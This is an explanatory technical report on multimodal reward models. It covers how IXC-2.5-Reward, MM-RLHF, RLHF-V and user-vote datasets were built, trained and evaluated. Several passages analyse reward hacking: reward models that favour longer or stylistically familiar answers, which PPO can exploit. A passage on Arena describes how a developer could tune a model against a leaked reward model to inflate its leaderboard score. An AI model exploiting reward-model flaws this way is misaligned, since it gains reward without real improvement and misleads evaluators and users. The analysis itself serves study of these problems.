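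Descriptions like these are enough for another team to try a method. The BaseReward team tested the Seed1.5-VL approach with its own default data of about 200,000 pairs. The model's overall score on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 58.7% before training to 71.2% after. The team includes ByteDance researchers, who may have known more than the public report contains, so this is not a clean test of whether outsiders could do the same.

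The team also recommended separate reward models for text and multimodal prompts, as Xiaomi had used. In the team's experiments, adding multimodal data had not improved a reward model's accuracy on text-only benchmarks. A published design can therefore help other developers even without the weights.

A description of a reward model's design leaves out much of what determines its behaviour. Two developers could both train a model to output "1" or "2" and end up with very different reward models if they used different preference pairs. Although the reward shaped the finished VLM's weights, releasing them does not let anyone recover the reward model or use it to score a new response.

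### Licences and terms of use

A licence can grant only the rights that the licensor holds. Putting an MIT licence on a reward model gives neither the developer nor anyone who downloads the model rights over the photographs in the training data. Similarly, a team that releases preference pairs may own the labels it wrote while photographers, publishers or website users still own the images.

Most corpora mix data from many sources. For *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from 17 datasets covering charts, maps, documents, science questions and safety cases, among others. They added two datasets of preferences between generated images and the five open preference datasets. To use the full corpus commercially, a company would have to check the terms of all 24 datasets, some of which reuse material from older ones.

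Non-commercial licences are a common obstacle. The Creative Commons versions let people copy and adapt a work, but not for purposes primarily intended for commercial advantage. A developer who merges such a dataset into a larger corpus cannot remove that condition by choosing a more permissive licence for the whole. It is less clear whether the condition also covers the weights of a model trained on the data, because it depends on whether the law treats the weights as an adaptation of the data.

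Closed models also come with contractual limits. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. This matters for several projects in the table. GPT-4o labelled some of the pairs for IXC-2.5-Reward and wrote part of the Omni-Reward corpus, while *DT2IT-MRM* uses OpenAI models to write some of the answers and to score them. A small reward model that produces only a number might not compete with a chat service, but a VLM trained with that reward could.

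These terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customer, so the position of someone who downloads the finished pairs without agreeing to the terms is less certain. Human labels avoid the issue only if the answers in the pairs don't come from a closed model either.

### Why developers keep things private

Arena doesn't say in its announcement why it keeps its reward models and votes private. The most obvious inference is that they are commercially valuable. Arena attributes its advantage over AI judges to its large collection of real preferences, which a competitor could not easily reproduce. Skywork AI may have kept its human comparisons private for the same reason, since the labelling cost money.

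Privacy probably matters more for Arena than for most of the projects in the table, because its votes come with prompts from real users, who may have uploaded photographs of people or private documents. Removing usernames would not remove faces or addresses from the images. *DT2IT-MRM* and Omni-Reward have less of this problem because they draw mainly on existing research datasets. Privacy is a better reason for withholding the votes than for withholding the weights, although a trained model can retain traces of its data.

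The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to withhold Arena's weights. AutoEval's reward model helps determine a new model's first score on the leaderboard. A developer with a copy could generate many answers, train its model towards the ones that score highest, and enter the leaderboard with a model tuned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Later human votes might correct the ranking, but the inflated score would already have appeared on launch day, when it attracts the most attention.

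This concern should weaken as a reward model ages. Arena says that users' expectations change and that differences between models become subtler, so it has to keep adapting its reward model to recent votes. It could therefore release an old version after replacing it, with less risk to the current leaderboard. The old version would still be useful to researchers who want to know what Arena's voters prefer.

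None of these explanations fits BaseReward well. Its data is almost entirely public, it isn't used to vote on a leaderboard, and its developers present it as a baseline for others to build on. ByteDance's involvement may have made a release harder to approve, or the team may not have finished preparing one.

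## How IXC-2.5-Reward combined text, image and video preferences

Zang and colleagues assembled the training corpus for IXC-2.5-Reward in two parts. The first part is eleven existing preference datasets, which include both chosen and rejected answers. For the second, the team took questions that came with a good answer and produced the worse answers itself. All the chart, mathematics and video data comes from this second part.

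### The datasets

| Domain | Reused preference datasets | Sources of new pairs | Labeller of new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 instruction-following pairs (text) | In-house image data | Verifier |
| General knowledge and chat | UltraFeedback (text); WildVision-Battle, LLaVA-Critic, VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, MIA-DPO (images) | KVQA, A-OKVQA, PMC-VQA | GPT-4o |
| Safety | HHH Alignment, PKU-Safe, SHP, Anthropic HH-RLHF (text) | None | None |
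| Charts, diagrams and documents | None | ChartQA, DVQA, AI2D, IconQA, TQA, ScienceQA | GPT-4o |
| Mathematics and reasoning | None | GeoQA, CLEVR-Math, Super-CLEVR, TabMWP | Verifier |
| Video | None | TrafficQA, FunQA, MiraData | Probably GPT-4o |

People labelled some of the reused image datasets, and models labelled others. In WildVision-Battle, people asked their own questions and voted between two VLMs' answers. Closed models labelled the LLaVA-Critic and VLFeedback data, and open VLMs labelled RLAIF-V. MIA-DPO adds prompts with several images.

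The sixteen question-answering datasets are mostly older research collections. Questions in KVQA and A-OKVQA require knowledge from outside the picture, and those in PMC-VQA are about medical images. The chart and document group includes textbook pages and science diagrams. GeoQA has geometry problems, TabMWP has word problems about tables, and the two CLEVR datasets have questions about computer-generated scenes. For video, the team used questions about traffic events and surprising clips, as well as long videos with structured captions.

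All the safety datasets are text-only, so the reward model has to transfer much of what it learns about harmful requests to prompts with images. SHP is an odd fit for the safety group because it records which replies Reddit users found more helpful.

Zang and colleagues also included the text pairs so that the reward model could still judge text after training on images and video, and this seems to have worked. The model scored 88.6% on RewardBench, one point above a text-only reward model built on the same language model.

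The team reports neither the total number of pairs nor how many came from each dataset, so the corpus is hard to reproduce even though most of its sources are public. A developer who downloads everything in the table still has to guess the proportions of text, image and video pairs.

### Turning a question and answer into a preference pair

SFT datasets pair each prompt with one good answer. Zang and colleagues kept that answer as the chosen response, then had IXC-2.5, their own VLM, generate several alternatives for the same prompt. For general questions and text-rich images, they asked GPT-4o to compare the alternatives with the dataset's answer and used those it judged worse as rejected responses.

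Suppose a bar chart shows a city's bicycle rentals, with 420 in May, 510 in June and 465 in July. The question is "How many more rentals were there in June than in May?", and the dataset's answer is "90". IXC-2.5 might generate these three answers:

- "The chart shows 510 rentals in June and 420 in May, a difference of 90."
- "There were 45 more rentals in June than in May."
- "There were 510 rentals in June."

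GPT-4o should judge the first answer to be no worse than "90", so that answer produces no pair. The second answer subtracts July's figure instead of May's, and the third does not answer the question, so either can be the rejected half of a pair, with "90" as the chosen half.

The dataset's answer can never be the rejected response, which limits the effect of GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o misreads a chart, it may reject a good alternative, but it cannot rank a wrong alternative above the correct answer. If the dataset's answer is wrong, though, every pair made from it is likely to be wrong too.

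The two answers in a chart pair also differ in style. ChartQA answers are usually a number or a few words, while a VLM trained for conversation often writes a sentence. The pair above therefore trains the reward model to prefer a bare number to a sentence, as well as to prefer the correct answer, 90.

For mathematics and instruction following, Zang and colleagues used verifiers instead of GPT-4o. They write that the verifiers labelled both the chosen and the rejected data, so some chosen responses in these domains may be correct answers from IXC-2.5 rather than answers from the dataset.

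The IXC-2.5-Reward paper describes the video datasets as general, which suggests that GPT-4o judged those answers as well. The paper does not explain how GPT-4o was shown the videos, for example how many frames it received. A judge that sees only a few frames can miss the event the question is about.

### The instruction-following images

The image data for instruction following was private when IXC-2.5-Reward came out in January 2025. InternLM released it in May as MMIF-23k, which its announcement called a "portion" of the training data. In *MM-IFEngine*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on IXC-2.5-Reward, explain how they built it.

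The IXC-2.5-Reward team first discarded images with low resolution or little content, then assigned tasks to the rest. For images without questions, GPT-4o chose or wrote suitable tasks, using a list of 16 types as examples. For images from an existing dataset, the team reused the questions except multiple-choice ones, which leave little room for further instructions.

Next, the team added constraints from 32 categories, such as length, format, keywords and tone. A language model wrote the specific constraints, and a check then removed any that conflicted with the task. In one example, the task is to say what the chefs in a picture are doing. The answer must be 20 to 30 words long, start each sentence with a capital letter and use lower case elsewhere, and avoid mentioning the chef's gender or any particular utensil.

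Ding and colleagues obtained rejected responses by giving a VLM an incomplete version of the prompt. The four versions left out a third of the constraints, two thirds of them, all of them, or the image. A VLM that isn't given the rule about utensils may well mention a knife, and its answer is then rejected in favor of one that follows the full prompt. Without the image, the VLM can meet the word limit but has to guess what the chefs are doing.

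The differences this method produces range from subtle to obvious, since an answer written with two thirds of the constraints may break only one of them and an answer written with none may break them all. However, a VLM can accidentally satisfy a constraint it wasn't given, for example by describing the chefs without mentioning a utensil. Unless someone checks the answer, the pair then contains a rejected response that breaks no constraints.

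Ding and colleagues tested the pairs by tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on them with DPO. The model's scores rose by 10.2% on their own benchmark, 7.6% on MIA-Bench, which also tests instruction following with images, and 12.3% on the text-only benchmark IFEval. The pairs are therefore useful on their own, but these results are little evidence of how much they contributed to IXC-2.5-Reward.

The two papers' accounts also differ. Zang and colleagues report that verifiers labelled their instruction-following data, whereas Ding and colleagues created the rejected responses by removing parts of the prompt. The released collection may be a later version of the data that trained the reward model in January.

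### Averaging the hidden states

Zang and colleagues froze the vision encoder and the projector, and trained only the language model and the new scoring layer, or score head. IXC-2.5 had already learned to relate visual features to words, so they needed no captions or other data to teach it this. They also kept its method of dividing high-resolution images into smaller parts, which helps with small print on charts and documents.

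The score head takes the average of the hidden states of all tokens. If that average includes the image and the question, as the description suggests, a longer answer makes up more of it. With 1,000 tokens of image and question, a 10-token answer makes up about 1% of the average and a 200-token answer about 17%. Length has no such direct effect in a model that scores the last token, such as Skywork-VL Reward. Training can compensate for this effect, and the IXC-2.5-Reward team did not compare the two designs, so it is unclear whether averaging helped or hurt.

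IXC-2.5-Reward is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, although the paper's formula has a misplaced bracket. As printed, it applies the sigmoid only to the chosen answer's score, so the logarithm would be undefined whenever the rejected answer scored above 1.

InternLM's model card shows the scores for two answers about a photograph of a car. The user wants to buy the car and asks about its advantages and weaknesses. The answer that identifies it as a Mercedes-Benz G-Class scores 5.76, and the one that identifies it as a Ferrari F8 Tributo scores −2.84. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 8.6 means the first answer has a 99.98% chance of being preferred. The answers are similar in length and both list advantages before weaknesses, so the gap must come largely from which car they name. This is a single example chosen by the developers, and it is an easy one because few people would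 confuse a boxy off-road vehicle with a sports car.

### Training IXC-2.5 with PPO

Zang and colleagues used the reward model to train IXC-2.5 with PPO, producing IXC-2.5-Chat. They took the prompts from the preference corpus. Most covered general chat and instruction following, and others covered documents, mathematics and video to keep the model from losing ability in those areas.

The critic started as a copy of the reward model. At each token `t`, training measures how far the outcome differs from the critic's estimate `V`:

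`δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)`

Here `r_t` is the reward, `s_t` is the text so far and `γ` is a discount of 0.99. A positive `δ_t` means that the answer now looks better than it did one token earlier. A token can also affect what comes later, so its advantage `A_t` includes the differences at later tokens, with less weight the further away they are:

`A_t = δ_t + γ · β · A_{t+1}`

With `β` set to 0.95, the weight falls by about 6% per token, so a difference ten tokens later counts for 54% of its value. The critic is trained to predict `A_t + V(s_t)`, so its estimates improve along with the VLM.

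PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely, but only up to a limit. It divides a token's probability under the current VLM by its probability under a reference version, and ignores gains from ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token has an advantage of 2 and has become 1.5 times as likely, the formula gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 instead of 3, and making the token even more likely would not increase that value.

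The table compares the VLM before and after this training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | IXC-2.5 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | Questions from real users | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MIA-Bench | Instruction following | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| MM-MT | Instruction following in conversation | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| MM-Vet v2 | A mix of skills | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench | General knowledge and perception | 79.4 | 79.0 |
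| MMMU | College-level subjects | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MMStar | General visual questions | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics, with the problem in the image | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| MathVision | Competition-style mathematics | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| OCRBench | Text recognition | 69.0 | 70.0 |

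AI judges graded the first four benchmarks, and every score rose. The largest gain was on WildVision, where IXC-2.5 passed the previous best open VLM with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which had scored 67.3. GPT-4o scored much higher, at 89.2. On MM-Vet v2, the trained model was still below the best open VLM of its size, which scored 58.1.

WildVision was also the benchmark closest to the training data. The reward model learned from WildVision-Battle, and the same project collected both that dataset's votes and the benchmark's questions. IXC-2.5 was therefore trained to please much the same users whose questions it was tested on. This is a sensible way to improve a chat model, but the 37.1-point gain probably overstates the improvement on other kinds of conversation. IXC-2.5 gained 3.6 points on MIA-Bench, which has no such link to the reused datasets, although the model also had less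 room to improve there.

The other nine benchmarks have fixed answers. Five scores rose and four fell, mostly by small amounts, which supports the team's claim that PPO did not damage these abilities. The largest drop was 1.7 points on ChartQA, even though the corpus contains ChartQA questions. This may be because the benchmark matches the text of short answers, and training for conversation may have made the VLM less likely to give them.

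The corpus includes video and the reward model accepts it, but none of the thirteen benchmarks uses video, so these results do not show whether PPO improved IXC-2.5's answers to questions about video. Zhang and colleagues list the reward model's accuracy in *DT2IT-MRM* as 88% on the video pairs in MM-RLHF's small benchmark.

### The length filter

Preference data often favours longer answers, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length. PPO makes the problem worse because the VLM can earn more reward by writing more. To prevent this, Zang and colleagues removed pairs whose chosen response was much longer than the rejected one. They set the limit as a ratio of the two lengths but did not publish the ratio.

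The filter only removes pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one. It would remove a pair in which a 300-word description is preferred to a 50-word one, but keep the bicycle-rental pair, in which a bare number is preferred to a sentence. The remaining data therefore leans more towards shorter chosen answers than the full data did.

To measure the filter's effect, the team trained a second reward model without it and repeated PPO with that model. The table also includes best-of-N selection from four answers, using the reward model trained with the filter. The token counts are averages on WildVision.

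| Version | Tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without the filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| With the filter, best of four | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Without the filter, answers were 32% longer and scored higher on all four benchmarks. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the benchmarks' grading instructions, which don't penalize length, and to judges such as GPT-4, which tend to rate longer answers higher even when the extra detail is unnecessary. They kept the filter despite the lower scores because they wanted to improve the experience of users.

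This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Some of the extra 87 tokens may have been useful, and the team did not ask people which version they preferred. The unfiltered reward model was also trained on more pairs, which could account for part of the gain.

The last row of the table is better evidence that good answers need not be long. Choosing the best of four answers beat the unfiltered version on three of the four benchmarks, and the chosen answers were 78 tokens shorter on average.

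Longer answers are also unlikely to explain most of the PPO gain on WildVision. The team did not report how long IXC-2.5's answers were before PPO, so the training may have lengthened them. But the 87 extra tokens in this comparison raised the score by only 1.6 points, while PPO raised it by 37.1.

### Results with other VLMs

Zang and colleagues tested the reward model only on IXC-2.5, the model they had built it from. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues used it to choose among four answers from each of three other VLMs: InternVL2.5-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across three benchmarks, scores rose by 0.6 to 3.9 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost one point on MM-Vet.

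They also used IXC-2.5-Reward to build preference pairs and trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on them with DPO. The model's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended visual conversation, rose from 78.7 to 82.5. Pairs built with the newer Skywork-VL Reward raised it only to 80.6, and the IXC-2.5-Reward pairs also led to higher scores on the other two benchmarks.

The reward model is therefore useful for VLMs outside its own family, though the gains from using it to choose among answers were often small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the three VLMs, gained the least. A reward model built on an older VLM may do little to improve the answers of a newer VLM that makes fewer obvious mistakes.

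### Cleaning training data

Zang and colleagues support using the reward model to clean SFT data by reporting a "strong correlation" between low scores and faulty examples, but they give no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is a figure showing four low-scoring examples with human experts' notes on what was wrong with each.

Three of the four examples come from ALLaVA, an image dataset that GPT-4V helped generate. An answer with hallucinated details about a city skyline scored −5.82. A question and answer about a peaceful lake scored −3.23 because they did not match the image, and a record with no question or answer scored −3.42. The fourth example, from the video dataset LLaVA-Video-178K, had text unrelated to its video and scored −3.48.

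These examples show that some low scores point to real faults, but not how many do. Zang and colleagues don't report counting the faulty examples in random samples of low-scoring and high-scoring data, which would show how often low scores are right and how many faults the model misses. They also don't report the more important test, which would be to train one VLM on the full dataset and another on the cleaned version.

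The scores also don't rank faults by severity. The empty record is useless for training, yet it scored higher than the skyline answer, which at least described a city. A one-line program could find empty records, so the reward model is more valuable for catching text that doesn't match its image. Even for this, a single cut-off might remove many good examples from one domain and miss bad ones in another, because average scores differ between domains.

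### Criticisms of the corpus

In *DT2IT-MRM* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues first object that all the corpus's rejected responses to general and text-rich questions come from one model, IXC-2.5, while the chosen responses come from other sources. A reward model can then learn to score responses lower simply because they are written in IXC-2.5's style. The bicycle-rental pair shows how this could happen. It would be a particular problem for PPO, because the VLM in training was IXC-2.5 and could earn reward by changing its style without becoming more accurate.

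Some evidence suggests that style affects IXC-2.5-Reward's scores. RM-Bench, a text-only benchmark, varies how polished the correct and incorrect answers look. The model chose correctly on 87.5% of the easy pairs, where the correct answer is more polished, but on only 47.4% of the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is sensitive to style. However, the text-only reward model built on the same language model had almost the same gap, scoring 85.4% and 45.1%. The new image pairs therefore can't be the main cause of the sensitivity on text, and RM-Bench can't measure how those pairs affected the model's judgement of images.

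The second objection in *DT2IT-MRM* is that most of the preferences are strong, meaning the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues argue that such data encourages overfitting and that a model needs a lot of it to learn well. Pairing reference answers with the mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter VLM probably does produce many strong preferences. But Zhang and colleagues don't measure how many this corpus contains, and the instruction-following images are a likely exception, since some of their rejected answers lack only a third of the constraints.

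They also object that GPT-4o compared responses without the reference answer. If it could not read a chart, it had no reliable way to tell which response was worse. The objection is weaker here than for datasets in which a judge ranks several model answers, because one of the two responses always came from the dataset itself. GPT-4o's mistakes could cause some responses to be wrongly rejected, but could not reverse a correct pair.

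Zang and colleagues name a different limitation. Most of their data is in English, so they warn that the reward model may judge other languages less well and may reflect the cultural views and biases of English-speaking communities. The model card lists English and Chinese as the model's languages, but the team's published results include no separate test in Chinese.

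## Preferences labelled by people

Zhang and colleagues had people label the preference pairs for MM-RLHF, whereas Zang and colleagues used GPT-4o and verifiers to label new pairs for IXC-2.5-Reward. Zhang and colleagues produced more than 120,000 pairs at a time when, by their count, most human-labelled datasets for VLMs had fewer than 10,000 samples.

Other teams required less work from their annotators, who compared two whole answers, corrected individual mistakes or voted for the answer they liked. A reward model learns different things from these kinds of labels.

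### Choosing 30,000 questions

Zhang and colleagues started with more than 10 million samples, mostly questions about images from public collections such as VLFeedback and the training data for LLaVA-OneVision. People could label only about 0.3% of them, so the selection method largely determined what the reward model would learn about.

The team classed an image question as long if GPT-4o's answer was more than 128 characters, or roughly 20 words. Of the image questions, 84% were short, 12% were long and 4% were multiple-choice, so a random sample would have contained mostly short questions. The team changed the ratio of long to short to multiple-choice questions to 4:5:1. The final set has 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images, as well as 4,235 questions about video and 1,999 about safety.

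To vary the pictures, the team used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. An algorithm sorted the images into 100 clusters, and the team drew questions at random from each. This stops common subjects, such as street scenes, from crowding out rarer ones, such as medical images. The team did not remove repeated questions, because a question like "What is in this picture?" has a different answer for each picture.

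The clustering has two weaknesses. It represents each video by its first frame, so it cannot distinguish clips that begin alike and then show different events. It also ignores image resolution, and few very detailed images ended up in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest this shortage is probably why training on MM-RLHF did not improve VLMs on high-resolution tests.

The team assembled part of the safety data itself. It took 850 samples on subjects such as violence, hacking and privacy from existing datasets and generated the questions with prompts from VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset. It also made 500 images with small alterations designed to mislead a VLM, and checked by hand that each one caused LLaVA-OneVision-7B to hallucinate.

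### Scoring, ranking and rescuing ties

Four models answered each question about images or safety: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B. Three answered each question about video. These were among the strongest VLMs of the time, so many of the differences between answers were small.

Annotators scored every answer for faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics, each on a five-level scale. A faithful answer correctly describes the objects in the image, their attributes and their relationships. A helpful answer follows the user's instructions and adds useful information. The ethics scale covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm. Annotators also wrote a short reason for each score, ranked all the answers and explained the ranking.

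Any two answers with different ranks form a preference pair. Four answers ranked without ties give six pairs and three answers give three, so the dataset could have produced about 167,000 pairs. It produced just over 120,000, which suggests that annotators often gave two answers the same rank.

A question on which all the answers tie would normally produce no pairs, so an annotator adds another answer. In the bicycle-rental example from the previous section, the correct answer is 90. If all four models answer "45", the annotator writes "90", which becomes the chosen answer. If all four answer "90", the annotator writes a wrong number, which becomes the rejected answer. For a long description, the annotator copies a good answer and changes part of it to make it false.

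The first rule is especially valuable because it keeps questions that are too hard for every model. But it always pairs a preferred human answer with a rejected model answer, so a reward model could learn to recognise human style instead of the correct number. Planting an error in a good answer avoids this because almost all the wording stays the same. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pairs came from either rule.

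### What the labels cost

More than 50 annotators worked on MM-RLHF for two months. Eight specialists in multimodal research checked samples of the work and sent poor labels back to be redone. A long question took more than eight minutes on average, so a single pass through the 9,575 long questions required roughly 1,280 hours. An appendix gives the average as six minutes, which would make the total about 960 hours. Neither total includes the specialists' checks, the repeated labels or the other 20,000 questions.

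Eight minutes spent ranking four answers can yield six pairs, or one every 80 seconds. Annotators for the VL-RewardBench benchmark took about 65 seconds to judge a single pair. However, the six pairs from one ranking share a prompt and four answers, so they contain less information than six pairs from different questions. MM-RLHF contains 120,000 pairs but only about 30,000 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues justify the expense with examples that GPT-4o labelled badly. One geometry question asks for the length of a side but does not give enough information to work it out. Two VLMs calculated an answer anyway, and GPT-4o ranked one of them first. The human annotator noticed that the problem had no solution. In another example, the multiple-choice options did not fit the question. GPT-4o still chose one of the answers, while the annotator rejected them all and wrote a better one.

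The examples show that human labellers can reject the question itself, which is a real advantage. It is unclear how often this matters, because the team selected the examples and did not count how many of the 30,000 questions were faulty.

### Learning from written reasons

The MM-RLHF reward model learns to write critiques from annotators' notes giving their reasons. These notes were very brief, so GPT-4o expanded them. It received the question, the answer and the note, with instructions to keep to the note's judgement, avoid speculation and not answer the question. A note such as "uses July instead of May" might become a few sentences on how the answer misread the chart.

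Training then minimises two losses at once:

`loss = −Σ log P(next token of the critique) − log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

The first term teaches the model to write the expanded reasons. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The table shows how often each version correctly ranked every pair for a prompt on a small test set drawn from MM-RLHF. In the last column, the trained model received human reasons at test time instead of writing its own critiques.

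| Prompt type | No critique | Short reasons | Expanded reasons | Human reasons at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Short | 60% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Multiple-choice | 80% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Video | 60% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Safety | 33% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Overall, as reported | 50% | 57% | 67% | 87% |

Learning to write critiques helped only on long questions and video. On the other three types, the full model did slightly worse than the version without critiques. Each type has only about ten prompts, so a single prompt can account for a ten-point difference, but the gain on long questions is too large to dismiss on that basis. Critiques may help more with long answers than with one-word answers because long answers contain more claims for the model to check before it settles on a score.

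The overall score of 50% reported for the version without critiques also looks too low. The percentages fit a test with six safety prompts and ten of every other type. With those counts, the category scores reproduce the reported total for every other model in the comparison, but they give 57% for this one. If the category scores are right, training on the short reasons made no difference overall, and expanding them added about 10 points rather than 17.

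The 87% in the last column also calls for caution, because annotators often state in their reasons that an answer is wrong, which reveals much of the label. Even so, human reasons did not help with safety prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model write several critiques and averaging the scores. Accuracy fell, because an occasional bad critique pulled the average in the wrong direction.

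### Using the reward model to weight pairs

Zhang and colleagues also used MM-RLHF to tune VLMs with DPO, which normally treats all pairs alike. The gap between first and fourth place is usually clearer than the gap between third and fourth, so they used their reward model to give clearer pairs more influence. They adjusted `β`, a DPO setting that scales the effect of each pair, according to the difference `δ` between the two answers' scores:

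`β = 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5δ)))`

A pair with a score difference of 0.2 gets a `β` of 0.105, and one with a difference of 2 gets 0.132. `β` stays between 0.1 and 0.15, and the upper limit prevents one extreme score from dominating training.

With this method, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's win rate on WildVision's benchmark rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. On the team's own safety tests, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. Scores for general knowledge on MMBench and MMStar each rose by less than one point. The dataset therefore had its largest effects on conversation and safety, which were apparently underdeveloped after SFT.

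The team also had LLaVA-OneVision-7B generate up to eight answers per question and ranked them with reward models. DPO on pairs of these answers worked much less well than DPO on the human-labelled pairs. Human labelling may not be the main reason, because the human-labelled answers came from much larger VLMs. The 7-billion-parameter model sometimes answered a question wrongly all eight times, which would have left even a human labeller with no good answer to choose.

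### Comparing whole answers

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) distinguishes between preference data made by ranking existing answers and data constructed by correcting or corrupting an answer. MM-RLHF uses ranking for most questions and construction for ties. Two earlier projects, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, each used one of these approaches.

LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers compared two answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations. If the answers tied, they chose the more helpful one. According to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 10,000 of these comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. The answers came from the project's own VLM, which reduces the risk that a reward model will learn to prefer one developer's writing style to another's.

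The resulting reward model was still poor at detecting hallucinations, so the team also gave it facts that people had already written about each image, usually five captions. If an answer mentions a dog and none of the captions does, that is evidence against the answer, even if the reward model interprets the image poorly. The model received these facts both in training and when scoring new answers during PPO.

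The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter VLM. LLaVA-Bench tests conversation, and higher scores on MMHal-Bench mean fewer hallucinations.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| PPO, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| PPO, 13-billion-parameter reward model with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

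The crowdworkers had made avoiding hallucinations their first priority, but PPO with the ordinary reward models did not reduce hallucinations and instead taught the VLM to write longer answers. The score improved only in the last version, which combined captions with penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The experiment does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties.

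Supplying facts takes little extra work and gets more from human labels when the images already have captions. It is much less useful for a photograph a user has just uploaded, which has no description to check against.

### Correcting single mistakes

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that ranking is the wrong task for annotators. If one description of a street gives the wrong number of cars and another includes a bicycle that isn't there, people may reasonably disagree about which is worse. Even a clear preference would not show what the correct description is.

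They express the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum:

`Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n`

Here `Y_p` is the quality people care about, `Y_s` is a misleading pattern such as a favourite word, and `Y_n` is harmless variation in phrasing. A ranking label covers all three together, so the model needs many pairs to learn which part matters.

RLHF-V's annotators rewrote only the false parts of an answer. The original became the rejected answer, and the corrected version became the chosen one. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of these corrections, 41% fixed mistakes about objects, 20% mistakes about positions and 17% mistakes about numbers.

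The full dataset has only about 1,400 pairs. Yu and colleagues trained the same VLM, Muffin, separately on this dataset and on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination comparisons. Just 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as the 2,200 comparisons did. This is strong evidence that a model learns more from each correction than from each comparison. However, the corrected answers were Muffin's own, whereas the comparisons involved another model's mistakes, which may have been less relevant to Muffin.

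In the team's best result, the share of Muffin's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% in a human evaluation with 146 prompts. Half of that reduction came from ordinary SFT on a dataset of short visual questions, which lowered the share to 65.1% before the model was trained on any corrections.

M-HalDetect is a larger dataset with a similar aim. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists it at 16,000 examples, with labels for individual clauses. Its annotators marked the inaccurate parts but did not correct them, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, a model trained on it has no corrected text to learn from.

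Corrections are less suitable for training a general reward model. The two answers in an RLHF-V pair have the same structure, level of detail and tone, so the pair doesn't show which structure or tone is better. Training a reward model to choose between two accurate explanations of a chart still requires people to compare whole answers.

### Votes from users

People who use VLMs will also label answers for free. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) set up a website where users upload an image, ask a question and vote on answers from two VLMs. The site normally hides the models' names until after the vote. It collected 8,076 votes in 102 days, and a later release, WildVision-Battle, contains about 10,400 conversations.

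*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the platform now called Arena. The votes came from about 14,000 users writing in 90 languages. Arena has since trained reward models on millions of comparisons that it keeps private.

| Dataset | Size | What people did | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | Over 120,000 pairs | Scored and ranked answers, with reasons | Three or four large VLMs per question |
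| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 pairs | Chose the answer with fewer hallucinations | The project's own VLM |
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 examples | Marked inaccurate clauses | InstructBLIP |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 pairs | Rewrote false parts of an answer | Muffin |
| WildVision | 8,076 votes | Voted on answers to their own questions | More than 20 VLMs |
| VisionArena | 30,000 votes | Voted on answers to their own questions | 17 VLMs |

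User votes come with the most realistic prompts because users ask about things they want to know. But a vote doesn't make a preference pair if it is a tie or rejects both answers. In WildVision, 979 votes were ties and 1,326 marked both answers as bad, which leaves 5,771 pairs with a winner. Fewer votes are usable on the tasks where models most need to improve. VisionArena's users rejected both answers for 31% of homework questions, compared with 11% of requests to describe an image. MM-RLHF's annotators would have written a correct answer in these cases.

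Chou and colleagues removed images with human faces from their public data to protect privacy, so the votes provide little guidance on describing people. They add that help for visually impaired users and medical images are underrepresented.

### When voters reward style

A vote records which answer a user liked, and Chou and colleagues stress that this is not a measure of factual accuracy. To find out how much style matters, they extended the Bradley-Terry model:

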